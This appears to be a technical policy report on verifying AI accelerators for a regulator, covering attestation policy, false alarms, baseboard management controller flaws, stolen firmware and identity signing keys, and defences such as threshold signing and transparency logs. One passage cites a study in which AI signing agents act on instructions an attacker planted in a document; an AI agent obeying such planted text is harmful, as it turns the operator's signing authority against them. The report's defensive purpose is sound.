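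A policy can reject old firmware by requiring either an exact hash or a minimum security version, and CoRIM supports both. A minimum version is easier to maintain because later releases pass automatically, but a later release might remove a logging function and still pass. Exact hashes avoid this problem, but the regulator then has to approve each release promptly. Either way, owners need a grace period after a security fix. The regulator should set its length in advance, assuming that an owner who benefits from the flaw will use all of it.

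**Missing evidence.** Under the IETF's default, a relying party does not assume a device is compliant until it receives an acceptable result. Without that default, an owner could avoid a bad report by sending none. But evidence can also be missing for innocent reasons. For example, the verifier, which is outside the data center, may be unreachable. The regulator's records should therefore distinguish "failed", "did not answer" and "could not be checked". A sensible policy might allow a GPU a few hours without evidence, then treat it as having failed.

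**Components that can't attest.** On the simplest old computers, the main processor could check an expansion card by reading its memory directly. Richardson and colleagues explain that this no longer works with modern connections such as PCIe, because the card's own firmware stands between its memory and the processor, and faulty firmware can return whatever the processor expects. A measurement of such a card by the server's CPU is therefore weak evidence. For some components, the regulator can remove the need for trust, for example by requiring encryption so that a network card only carries data it can't read. An accelerator that can't attest is different because it can do the regulated work itself, so the only good options are to remove it or have inspectors account for it. Intel's C software for collecting evidence returns an error if even one GPU in the server is of an unsupported type,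 but this only helps if the software can detect that GPU.

### 150 alarms a round

Policies that work for one server can become impractical for a fleet. Ten thousand servers with 15 components each produce 150,000 reports in every round of checks. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the reports from sound components fail anyway, because of a timeout, a corrupted message or a missing reference value. The figure is invented, and a regulator would need trials to find the real one. It would give

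150,000 × 0.001 = 150 false alarms per round.

With daily rounds, that is almost 55,000 false alarms a year. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that a sound server triggers at least one in a round is 1 − 0.999^15, or about 1.5 percent, so an all-or-nothing policy would reject about 149 sound servers every day. With 108 reports per rack, the same policy would reject 1 − 0.999^108, or about 10 percent, of sound racks each round.

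Now suppose that ten servers do contain a substituted GPU, and that the verifier detects all ten. The regulator would see about 160 alarms, of which only ten would be real. Inspectors who visited every flagged server would spend most of their time on machines with nothing wrong, and might well start to dismiss alarms from that site.

Repeating a failed check removes nearly all false alarms caused by transient faults. If a sound component fails 0.1 percent of the time and the two attempts are independent, only one in a million fails twice. That reduces the expected number of false alarms from 150 per round to 0.15, while a GPU with unapproved firmware fails both times. The second check should follow quickly so that the owner cannot fix the problem in between, and the verifier should keep the first result.

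Retries don't fix faults that persist. If a supplier releases new GPU firmware before it publishes the reference values, all 80,000 GPUs in the fleet could fail verification at once, and they would fail again on every retry. CoRIM helps with this by letting a server maker require the verifier to activate a complete set of reference values together or not at all, so that the verifier doesn't work from a half-updated list.

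Alarms with a common cause are easy to recognize if the verifier groups them by firmware version and failed check. When 80,000 GPUs report the same unknown hash on the day of a release, the most likely explanation is that the list of known hashes hasn't been updated yet. A hash reported by only one GPU in the world warrants an inspection. An owner who knows this will try to make cheating look like a late update, by changing firmware across the fleet or on the day of a release. The regulator can counter this by asking the manufacturer whether the new hash is genuine before closing the alarms. An owner who wants to hide a real mismatch also benefits from frequent false alarms and has little reason to help reduce them. The regulator could give owners a reason by charging them for repeated inspections.

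### Who runs the verifier?

The usual verifier for NVIDIA GPUs is NVIDIA's own, as are the services that supply reference values and check certificates. In its documentation, NVIDIA labels the use of its cloud verifier "Most Secure".

The label makes sense for a tenant because someone who has tampered with the tenant's server can't interfere with an appraisal done in the cloud. A regulator would get the same benefit from any computer that the server's owner doesn't control.

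Intel's Trust Authority looks more independent because Intel neither makes the GPU nor operates the data center, but it appraises only the CPU evidence itself. It forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and copies NVIDIA's answer into its own signed result. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result at all. Intel also accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so a rack of 72 would take at least nine requests, and the verifier would need other evidence that the results all concerned the same rack.

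Intel has an optional local verifier that appraises GPU evidence without sending it to NVIDIA, but it still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Open-source tools don't necessarily remove this dependence. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces software that anyone can use to collect evidence from GPUs and switches, but NVIDIA's service verifies that evidence.

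In the IETF draft *RATS Many-Verifiers* (2025), a "lead verifier" receives the evidence for a whole device and works with other verifiers that appraise its components. A regulator in that role could send the CPU evidence to Intel and the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, then compare session keys, inventory and topology itself. It would set its own policy for old firmware and missing reports, and it would keep the original evidence. It would also notice if valid results from two vendors described parts of different servers. But it would still rely on NVIDIA to say which hashes belong to genuine firmware, unless it could inspect the source code and reproduce the hashes.

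## What can a server's management controller undermine?

The checks that tie a server's GPUs to its CPU and switches leave out the baseboard management controller (BMC), which can turn off all of these components. A BMC is a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor, memory, operating system and, usually, network port. It draws standby power whenever the server is plugged in, so it keeps running when the main system is off or has crashed.

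A data center with thousands of servers can't send a technician to every machine that freezes. Through the baseboard management controller (BMC), an administrator can remotely restart a server, see its screen, type on its keyboard, read its sensors and install firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* notes that some of these jobs can be done while the main system is off. The BMC also works independently of the main operating system, so security software on the server may not detect that someone has taken over the BMC.

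On a DGX H100, NVIDIA's own eight-GPU server, the BMC lists the system's parts and each GPU's identifier and firmware version, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. A regulator could use this information for monitoring, but the same menu lets an administrator view and, in some cases, erase the event logs.

### A second controller beside the GPUs

Many AI servers contain another management controller. NVIDIA sells server makers a finished board, called HGX, that holds the GPUs and has its own HGX Management Controller (HMC). The HMC manages the GPUs and communicates with the server's BMC. Rack-scale systems have more controllers. Lenovo lists a BMC in each compute tray, one in each NVLink switch tray and a separate controller in the shelf that supplies the rack's power.

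Administrators long used a protocol called IPMI to send commands to BMCs. Its successor is Redfish, from the industry standards body DMTF. With Redfish, a program sends an ordinary web request, such as one for a list of processors, and receives structured text in reply. The requests are much the same whoever built the server, so a regulator could in principle query a mixed fleet with one program. Many controllers, including the BMC on NVIDIA's BlueField network card, still accept both protocols.

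The firmware behind these interfaces includes OpenBMC, which is open source and can be adapted by companies, and MegaRAC, a proprietary product that the American firmware company AMI sells to server makers.

Redfish standardizes the format of a response without guaranteeing that its contents are true, but it can also carry signed evidence. According to NVIDIA, a request to BlueField's BMC can fetch reports from two roots of trust. One is inside the card's main chip and measures its processor and network components. The other is a separate chip that measures the BMC's firmware. The BMC can withhold these reports, but it can't alter them without invalidating the signatures.

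### What a compromised BMC could falsify or block

An outsider who breaks into a server's baseboard management controller (BMC), or an owner who changes its settings or firmware, may use it against the regulator. The damage depends on whether the regulator relies on what the BMC reports or on data that a GPU has signed with its own key.

| Function | If the regulator relies on the BMC | If a GPU with its own root of trust signs the evidence |
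|---|---|---|
| Firmware version | BMC can falsify or block it | BMC can block it if it carries the report, otherwise observe at most |
| Telemetry, such as temperature and activity | Can falsify or block it | Can block it |
| Power readings | Can falsify or block them | Can still falsify the server's total, which no GPU measures |
| Inventory | Can invent or omit parts | Can omit a GPU but not invent one |
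| Time | Can falsify the times in its log | Can delay a reply, which the verifier's clock will show |
| Recovery and updates | Can block them or falsely report success | Can block them, but can't make the GPU accept unsigned firmware |

A BMC gets the firmware version on its dashboard from the GPU or the HMC. Altered BMC firmware could display any version number instead.

GPU inventories are harder to verify with signatures. If a BMC reports nine GPUs in a server that has eight, a challenge exposes the false entry because the ninth can't sign. If it reports seven, all seven sign correctly, and their evidence doesn't reveal the eighth. A regulator looking for unreported GPUs therefore can't rely on the BMC's list.

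Telemetry has a similar weakness. A regulator might look for training runs by monitoring how hard the GPUs are working, but a compromised BMC could report that a busy server is idle. The main operating system provides a second set of GPU readings, and the rack's power shelf provides its own readings. If all three sources agree, an accidental error is unlikely. But the same owner normally administers all three, so their agreement is much weaker evidence against deliberate falsification than a reading from a meter outside the owner's control would be.

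The BMC's log also uses the BMC's clock, which an administrator can set, so an entry recording a GPU's disappearance on May 3 is weak evidence of the date. Signed replies don't solve this, because the log may be the only record of what happened between two challenges.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) can undermine recovery from a flaw when the regulator wants owners to install a fix quickly. The update often travels through the BMC, which can discard it and report that the installation succeeded. If the GPU accepts old versions, the BMC could install one of those instead. A fresh signed measurement would reveal that the fix is missing, but wouldn't install the fix.

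*A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, lists cruder possible effects of a management controller takeover, including permanent hardware damage and endless restarts that operators might have to visit the machines to stop. A GPU's root of trust protects the GPU's private key and the choice of which firmware it runs, but it can't keep the GPU powered or ensure that messages leave the data center. It also depends on voltages and temperatures staying within certain limits, which the management controllers help maintain.

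The server's main system may be more exposed than its GPUs. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware package from AMI. Once they controlled the BMC, they also took control of the server's main operating system and showed that they could disable its secure boot. They reported the vulnerabilities to AMI so that it could fix them. After such a takeover, a monitoring program that runs in an ordinary operating system, such as NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent, would be unreliable. A confidential virtual machine is better protected because its designers assume that the BMC may be hostile.

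### The MegaRAC flaw

In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC that let a remote attacker bypass the login and take full administrative control of a BMC. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

SecurityWeek reported that the flaw affected servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. It also reported that millions of devices use AMI's BMC technology, including some from Dell, Huawei and NVIDIA, although that alone doesn't mean they had the flaw. HPE's March 20 bulletin concerned its Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server, according to TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers*. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2024-54085*, also lists several NetApp products.

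AMI fixed the firmware, but each server maker had to build the fix into its own products, and each owner had to install it. On June 25, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on that list. CISA did not name the attackers or their victims. Federal agencies had until July 16 to apply the fix or, if none was available, stop using the product.

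### Supermicro's firmware checks

Supermicro, one of the largest makers of AI servers, had a flaw in a different safeguard, the signature check on new BMC firmware. Its January 2025 *Vulnerability Disclosure* reported that an attacker could get modified firmware past this check on dozens of the company's motherboards. A researcher at NVIDIA had found the flaw. Supermicro released corrected firmware and said it knew of no malicious use.

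That fix was incomplete. In September 2025, the security company Binarly disclosed another way to get altered firmware accepted and traced it to the January repair (*Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) described two flaws disclosed that month, at least one of which defeated the check in what Supermicro calls its root of trust. In 2026, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* reported two more flaws in firmware authentication. More than 100 board models needed an update, and some had to install a transitional version first. Supermicro again knew of no malicious use.

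A regulator should be cautious about the phrase "signed BMC firmware", because a signature is only as reliable as the code that checks it. Here, the function that checks it went through three rounds of repairs, and the flaws affected boards from several product generations.

### From the BMC to the GPU board

Two other flaws from 2025 concerned the boundary between the server's BMC and NVIDIA's HMC. In March, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned of a flaw, with a severity score of 8.1, that could let someone with administrator rights on the BMC become an administrator on the HMC of a Hopper eight-GPU board. In September, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) listed a flaw with the same effect in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. NVIDIA fixed both. According to its *Security Bulletin* (2025), the later update blocks unauthorized access from the BMC to the HMC.

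Neither notice reports that the flaw exposed a GPU's private key or made a GPU accept unsigned firmware. The flaw would undermine whatever the regulator learned through the HMC. A verifier that compared the BMC's inventory with the HMC's might not have had two independent accounts, because the same administrator could have written both.

### Severity scores assume a different attacker

Security teams rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which takes account of how hard an attack is and how much damage it does. It also lowers the score if the attacker needs special privileges first. For a flaw that attackers can exploit easily over a network, without help from a victim, and that gives them complete control of the affected component, version 3.1 reduces to

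score ≈ 5.87 + 4.57 × P, rounded up to one decimal place.

P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.27 if the attacker must already be an administrator. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the public record of one of the September flaws, lists it as requiring administrator access. The flaw therefore scores 7.2, whereas it would score 9.8 if the attacker needed no account.

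Requiring administrator rights doesn't stop a server's owner, who already has them. Heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reports that an attacker could exploit the Hopper flaw only with administrative access to the BMC, so this requirement wouldn't stop an owner either.

A regulator might therefore rank the 2025 flaws in the opposite order from their severity scores. The MegaRAC flaw scored higher, but it let attackers bypass a login for which the owner already has the password. Supermicro's flaws do more to help an owner deceive a regulator, because they let the owner run BMC firmware that Supermicro had never approved.

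The MegaRAC flaw still matters to a regulator because an outsider could use such a flaw to stop a rival's licensed chips from reporting or to damage them. An owner whose servers stopped reporting could also blame an intruder, and a recent, well-publicized flaw would make the excuse plausible.

### New cases in 2026

In August 2026, HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, presented more than a dozen new flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs). runZero lists OpenBMC, MegaRAC and the controllers of Supermicro, HPE and Dell among the affected products, and TechSpot also lists firmware that NVIDIA derived from OpenBMC. On some systems, an administrator could install altered firmware that stays in place, or replace the keys that the BMC uses to check firmware. A server's owner would have the privileges to do either.

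Moore also scanned for vulnerable controllers. Of more than 86,000 BMCs reachable from the public internet, 54 percent had at least one critical flaw, as did nearly 29 percent of 126,761 BMCs inside company networks. Most of the scanned BMCs were presumably in ordinary servers, so these percentages are not estimates for AI data centers, where operators may take more care.

A regulator and a server's owner might compromise on a read-only BMC account, which would let the regulator see the BMC's readings without changing anything. But IBM's *Security Bulletin* reports that read-only users of the OpenBMC firmware in some of its Power servers could make themselves administrators. IBM has released a fix, but an owner who had not yet installed it could reasonably have refused the regulator an account.

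The other case involved cloud customers. In July, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, software that cloud companies use to set up whole physical servers for customers. A user who had permission to set up a server could also send commands to its BMC. OpenStack has since fixed the flaw. So when an owner rents out entire machines, a regulator may be wrong to assume that only the owner can influence their BMCs.

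### What the remedies leave open

The best-known guidelines for protecting firmware are the *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They describe mechanisms that protect firmware against unauthorized changes, detect changes that get through and restore a sound copy. They cover management controllers and GPUs as well as the main start-up firmware, according to AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*.

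A server can meet the guidelines to different degrees. In AMI's summary, a "protected" server meets the requirements for preventing changes, a "recoverable" server can detect and repair corruption, and a "resilient" server does all of this for every critical device. A regulator could require one of these grades in a purchasing rule.

The guidelines are about *unauthorized* changes, however, and in a private data center the owner decides much of what counts as authorized. An owner can set the BMC's clock back or clear its log without tampering with any firmware. Checks for unauthorized changes also wouldn't have caught the MegaRAC flaw, because it was in AMI's genuine code. Recovery can destroy evidence by overwriting the altered firmware with the approved version, so the server would need to save the altered version's hash somewhere safe first.

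A separate root of trust, which is a small additional chip, can check the BMC's firmware before the BMC runs it. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists two such chips on the DGX B300, one for the BMC and one for the main start-up firmware. Some newer BMC chips have the check built in instead, using the Caliptra design. Either approach shifts trust to a smaller component that does less and is easier to examine, though the Supermicro cases show that this component can also fail.

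For a regulator, the greater benefit is that the separate chip can sign a measurement of the BMC's firmware, as BlueField's does. The verifier can then add the BMC to its list of attested parts and reject servers whose BMC runs an unknown version. The measurement wouldn't show how the administrator has configured an approved version.

**Open firmware.** Anyone can read OpenBMC's code, which makes it harder to hide a function there. Open code still has mistakes, and in September 2026 runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI. Manufacturers also modify the code, so reading the public version may reveal little about the one in a particular server. The regulator would need the exact source and a way to reproduce the hash that the server reports. An owner that can build its own BMC firmware from the open code can also leave out whatever the regulator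 wanted, so a rule would have to require hardware that runs only approved builds.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs, runs a program called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), in which approved security firms review a manufacturer's firmware, including code that the public can't see. The program publishes a short report that identifies the reviewed version by its hash. A verifier could compare that hash with the one a server attests, which would connect the review to a particular machine. Each firmware update changes the hash and may need another review. The reviewers look mainly for flaws that would let an attacker in, so they might not comment on a feature that cloud companies want, such as one that lets the administrator erase logs.

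NVIDIA and runZero both advise owners to put BMCs on a separate network that outsiders can't reach. The advice is sound, but many owners ignore it. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, July 2026) reports that researchers found more than 36,000 BMCs on the public internet that had a flaw dating from 2013. An isolated network would have kept most attackers from reaching these BMCs or the MegaRAC login.

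Isolating the management network protects the owner from outsiders, but it doesn't protect the regulator from the owner, whose staff run the network and have the passwords for everything on it. Isolation can also hinder the regulator, because remote checks need a path into the network that an intruder might also use. A gateway that let in only random challenges and let out only signed reports would expose the network much less than a BMC login would. The owner could still disconnect the gateway, so the regulator's policy on missing evidence would have to cover disconnection.

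## What happens to the other layers if a vendor's signing keys are stolen?

A management controller can't alter a GPU's signed report, because it lacks the GPU's private key. But anyone who obtained the right private key could write a false report, and its signature would pass every check. Most of the technical guarantees described so far depend on keys that companies such as NVIDIA, Intel and Supermicro have to protect for years, because they need the same keys to sign the next update or batch of chips.

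### Four kinds of key

The damage from a theft depends on what the key signs.

| The key signs | What a thief could make others believe | Layers deceived | Repair for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Malware is the chipmaker's software | The server's operating system | Operating system updates can block the key |
| Device firmware | Altered firmware is approved | The chip, and any layer that relies on the chip to enforce a rule | Possible only if the chip can switch to another key |
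| Device identities | A fake chip is genuine | The verifier, and every layer that relies on its answer | The maker must certify its genuine chips again |
| Licenses or verifier results | A chip has permission, or has passed its checks | The chip (licenses) or the regulator (results) | Licenses need a firmware update, results need no change to the chip |

Windows checks the signature on a driver, the software that controls a device, before loading it, so a stolen driver-signing key mainly helps outsiders who want to get malware onto a machine. The key is of little use to a server's owner, who already decides what runs there and can usually turn the signature check off. If the driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a verifier can compare its hash with that of an approved version, and an altered driver would fail this comparison even with a valid signature.

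A firmware key is much more useful to an owner. Secure boot accepts any firmware the key has signed, including versions without the license check or activity log. CNAS (2024) suggested installing early governance features on exported chips through firmware updates, and anyone with the firmware key could remove those features the same way. Measured boot limits the damage if a verifier checks the firmware's hash, because altered firmware has a hash the verifier doesn't recognize. But if the stolen key also signs the code that takes the measurements, the reported hashes may be false.

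A thief with the key that certifies device identities could make an ordinary computer pass as an H100 with approved firmware. A program on the computer would create a key pair, sign a certificate for it and answer the verifier's challenges. Measured boot offers no protection because there is no chip to measure. The thief still can't impersonate a particular existing chip, because that chip's private key has never left it. A verifier that has the factory's complete list of public keys could therefore reject the fake chips, while one that only follows certificates back to the manufacturer would accept them.

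A thief who stole the key that signs licenses could authorize smuggled chips. Each chip checks licenses against a public key it stores, so replacing the stolen key means updating every chip, and an owner with forged licenses has a reason to avoid the update. Recovery is easier if the stolen key signs verifier results, because the regulator checks those on its own computer and can stop accepting the key within minutes.

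### NVIDIA's stolen driver certificates

NVIDIA learned of an intrusion on February 23, 2022, according to IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. A group called LAPSUS$ then leaked stolen files, including two of the company's code-signing certificates. Within days, researchers found malware signed with them, as IT Pro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) reports. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted certificates issued before July 29, 2015 without proof of the signing date.

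These were driver keys. They would not get altered firmware past an H100's secure boot, which relies on keys fused into the chip.

Whether the group also took firmware-signing keys is harder to establish. Digital Trends' *Hackers stole top secret GPU details then Nvidia hit back* reports that the group claimed to have a terabyte of data, including firmware and "everything about falcon". SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* describes Falcon as NVIDIA's control and security processor. Documentation could help someone look for flaws in that processor, but it would not let them sign firmware. The claims that Digital Trends quotes don't mention firmware keys, and there is no public confirmation that the group had any, but the phrase about Falcon is too vague to rule it out.

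### The MSI leak and keys in fuses

The keys stolen from the computer maker MSI in 2023 were closer to the hardware. Intel Boot Guard makes a computer's processor check the start-up firmware before running it. As 3mdeb's *Dasharo TrustRoot Ephemeral Key Incident* (2025) explains, one-time fuses hold a hash of the computer maker's public key. The processor hashes the public key in the firmware and uses that key to check the rest of the chain only if the two hashes match.

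The ransomware group Money Message broke into MSI and published a 1.5-terabyte archive. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) count four Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI devices, 27 firmware image signing keys affecting 57 products, and another key affecting 14 devices from several manufacturers.

Computer makers generate Boot Guard keys themselves, and these "are not Intel signing keys", according to an Intel statement quoted by Mujtaba in *MSI Breach Leaks Intel BootGuard & OEM Image Signing Keys*. A leaked key therefore affects only the computers whose fuses hold the matching hash, but the damage to those computers is permanent because nobody can rewrite the fuses. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani were still finding firmware that used leaked Boot Guard keys.

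Boot Guard keys have also leaked from sources other than MSI. In October 2022, somebody uploaded five Boot Guard keys and a sixth private key to GitHub, affecting 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2025, researchers found two more Boot Guard keys in a firmware update package for Clevo computers. Matrosov and Pagani identified the same two keys in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices, so the leak also affected another company's products. CERT/CC published an official notice about the leak that October, *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025).

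### PKfail and other keys that nobody had to steal

In July 2024, the security company Binarly disclosed PKfail, a vulnerability involving the Platform Key, which is the master key of Secure Boot on PCs and servers. Its holder can decide which other keys the machine trusts when it loads an operating system. AMI had supplied computer makers with test keys, some labeled "DO NOT TRUST", and several makers shipped products that still contained them. The private half of one test key had leaked the year before.

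About 10 percent of the firmware that Binarly examined still contained test keys. Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw affects 972 devices 791 firmware* reports that the number of known affected models later rose from 513 to 972. Binarly (2024) found test keys in enterprise servers, cash machines and voting machines. In CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), Fujitsu lists its data-center servers as affected and Supermicro says it has fixed the problem. Phoenix, another firmware supplier, told CERT/CC that every independent firmware vendor has had a customer forget to replace test keys.

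The Platform Key is a firmware key, but it sits one step above Boot Guard and isn't stored in fuses. Owners can replace it with a firmware update or a re-keying tool, so PKfail was much easier to repair than the MSI leak, even though it affected more models.

Matrosov and Pagani also found a test key in the BMC firmware of some Supermicro servers. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that it protected the key as carefully as a production key. The researchers accept that the key had not leaked but dispute that it was protected that carefully. If the key leaked, a thief could sign BMC firmware for those servers, with the effects on inventories and power readings described earlier.

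Google researchers found a related failure in AMD's CPUs. The CPUs checked signatures on microcode, their lowest-level instructions, using an example key printed in a public NIST document. An attacker with high privileges, such as a server's owner, could load altered microcode and change how the CPU behaved. No key was stolen, but the effect was the same as if AMD had lost a firmware key. The flaw affected AMD's EPYC server CPUs, which also run its CVMs. AMD released updates.

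### Microsoft's lost key

The best-documented theft involved a Microsoft key for signing login tokens, which are short statements that a user has already proved who they are. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to China used the stolen key to sign its own tokens and read the email of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, including the US commerce secretary's. A relying party uses a verifier result in a similar way, as a statement that a machine has already passed its checks.

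The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, describes a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021, but that still worked in 2023. Microsoft staff replaced such keys by hand, and the company stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys.

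The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let the key open business and government accounts too. A regulator could make the same mistake by accepting a key meant for one generation of chips, or for test equipment, as proof about all chips.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on June 15, when it noticed unusual access to its mail in a log that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers who paid for a premium license. Microsoft invalidated the key later that month. It investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

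The review also mentions an older case that is closer to device identities. In 2011, intruders stole secret keys from the security company RSA. These keys generated the login codes for RSA's SecurID tokens, small devices that tens of millions of people used to prove who they were.

No comparable loss of an AI chipmaker's firmware or identity key was publicly known by December 2026. The year's clearest key exposure involved ordinary software. Mozilla revoked the key used to sign Linux downloads of Firefox and Thunderbird after finding an unencrypted copy in one of its private code repositories, according to Security Arsenal's *Mozilla Revokes Firefox and Thunderbird Linux Signing Key After Private Repo Exposure* (2026). There was no public sign that anyone had stolen the key.

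### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates a private key and signs with it internally. *Governable AI* (2025) describes an HSM chip that can only generate a key pair, export the public key, and sign a hash sent to it. The paper considers the private key safe from theft because it assumes nobody attacks the device physically. That assumption is more reasonable in a chipmaker's guarded signing room than in a data center whose owner is under suspicion.

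A hardware security module (HSM) prevents a signing key from being copied, but it signs whatever an authorized user submits. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, study AI agents that sign software for their operators. Once a signing session is open, the hardware can't distinguish the operator's intended requests from those an attacker planted in a document the agent read. Much the same problem arises when a person signs from a compromised laptop.

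How much a hardware security module (HSM) limits the damage depends on the kind of key. The intruders at Microsoft needed a steady supply of new tokens, and if the key had been kept in an HSM, they would have lost that supply as soon as Microsoft shut them out. Someone who wants to bypass a rule on chips may need to get only one altered firmware file signed, and that file would then work on every chip that accepts the key.

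HSMs can also be slow and expensive when a company needs many signatures. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that they may not be practical at every scale and asks for another form of isolated storage in those cases. Firmware releases are rare enough that speed should not be a problem.

### Three of five custodians

Threshold signing divides the power to sign among several people or organizations. In a 3-of-5 scheme, it takes any three of the five custodians to produce a signature.

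One way to divide a key uses a curve. Let the secret be s = 7, and choose

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x².

The custodians receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15, f(3) = 22, f(4) = 31 and f(5) = 42. Three points determine a curve of this type, so the first three custodians could recover the secret as

f(0) = 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7.

Two points fit infinitely many such curves, with different values of s. Real schemes use remainders after division by a very large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret. In threshold signing, each custodian uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature without anyone reassembling the key. Chips already sold could check this signature without modification if the chipmaker's existing key uses a suitable signature type. If the chipmaker divides an old key, though, somebody may have kept a complete copy.

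If three of five custodians must sign each update, an attacker has to compromise three of them to forge one. Losing three also blocks every future update, because only two remain. In general, an attacker can forge updates in a k-of-n scheme by compromising k custodians, and updates stop if n − k + 1 custodians are lost. Requiring four of five signatures therefore makes forgery harder, but losing two custodians is then enough to block updates. A custodian who refuses to sign, or whose government forbids it, counts as lost.

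Suppose each custodian has a 5 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single custodian. The improvement depends heavily on independence. If all five use the same model of HSM, one flaw could compromise them all. If all five approve whatever hash the chipmaker's build server sends them, an attacker only needs to control that server. To be a real check, at least three custodians would have to build the firmware from its source code themselves and compare the hashes, which takes skilled staff and delays urgent fixes.

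In December 2025, 3mdeb, which develops firmware for the laptop maker NovaCustom, disclosed that an engineer had mistakenly published a file signed with a temporary test key. Customers who used the file to lock their laptops between October 24 and December 5 may have permanently written the test key's hash into the fuses. 3mdeb had already deleted the private key, so those laptops can't receive firmware updates and need new motherboards. If three custodians of an AI chip's only firmware key lost their shares, every chip that used the key would also be unable to receive updates. The remaining custodians can prevent this by issuing replacement shares before a third is lost.

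Threshold schemes could also apply to licenses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that chips could require cryptographic consent from several parties before they run. A blocked license would stop compliant chips within one renewal period, whereas a blocked firmware update might do no harm until someone found a flaw.

### Expiry and revocation

A short-lived certificate limits how long a stolen key is useful, and the Cyber Safety Review Board suggests replacing keys automatically, perhaps every month. But expiry helps only if systems reject expired certificates. Windows accepted NVIDIA's expired certificates, and when Matrosov and Pagani examined 21,610 firmware images containing a certificate for one of Intel's integrity checks, more than 67 percent had an expired one. Replacing keys by hand can also cause outages, like the one that led Microsoft to stop doing so. Monthly replacement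 would suit keys for licenses and verifier results, but not a key whose hash is in a chip's fuses.

Revocation means telling everyone to stop accepting a key or a particular signed file before it expires. It can't begin until somebody notices the problem. According to Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain*, Microsoft revokes a driver certificate only after someone finds and reports malware signed with it. NVIDIA's leaked certificate has since been revoked, according to the same source.

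Each machine then has to be updated. PCs and servers keep a list of forbidden start-up programs, and in a June notice Sarvepalli (2026) told administrators to update that list after researchers found flaws in signed programs. The list itself can be incomplete. Matrosov and Pagani found that the version on the website of the UEFI Forum, the standards body for start-up firmware, lacked entries in Microsoft's version. Manufacturers that used the UEFI Forum's version remained exposed to a publicly known flaw for more than six months.

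An owner who benefits from a stolen key won't install the update that revokes it, so revocation is much more dependable at the verifier, which the regulator can control, than inside the chip. But if the verifier rejects a chipmaker's identity certificate, it also rejects every genuine chip certified under it until the chipmaker has issued new certificates from its factory records.

### Counters, logs and second signatures

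A rollback counter stops a chip from returning to old firmware. Suppose a chip has 64 one-time fuses for its counter and has blown five of them. It refuses any firmware with a security version below five. When the vendor fixes a serious flaw, it releases version six, which blows another fuse. The chip will then never again accept version five, even though the vendor's signature on it is genuine, and even if version six turns out to have a worse fault. The vendor can do this only until the fuses run out.

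Rollback counters stop a chip from running older, flawed firmware, but they do little against a stolen key because the thief can give altered firmware any version number. To stop trusting the stolen key, a chip needs room for a second public key and a fuse that disables the first. The chipmaker has to provide both before manufacture, and the owner has to install the update that blows the fuse. A verifier could require evidence that the old key is disabled, collected by permanent start-up code that the thief can't change with the stolen key.

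Public logs make it harder to forge firmware secretly. The vendor records the hash of every firmware release in a log that anyone can read and that accepts only additions. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, so proving that a release is among a million entries takes only about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is just over a million). If chips or verifiers reject firmware that isn't in the log, a thief has to publish the altered version's hash there, and the vendor can see an entry it didn't make.

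But somebody has to watch the log, and the firmware may already be running by the time they raise the alarm. A dishonest log operator could also show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the top value they each see. And a vendor might not want competitors to see how often it fixes its firmware.

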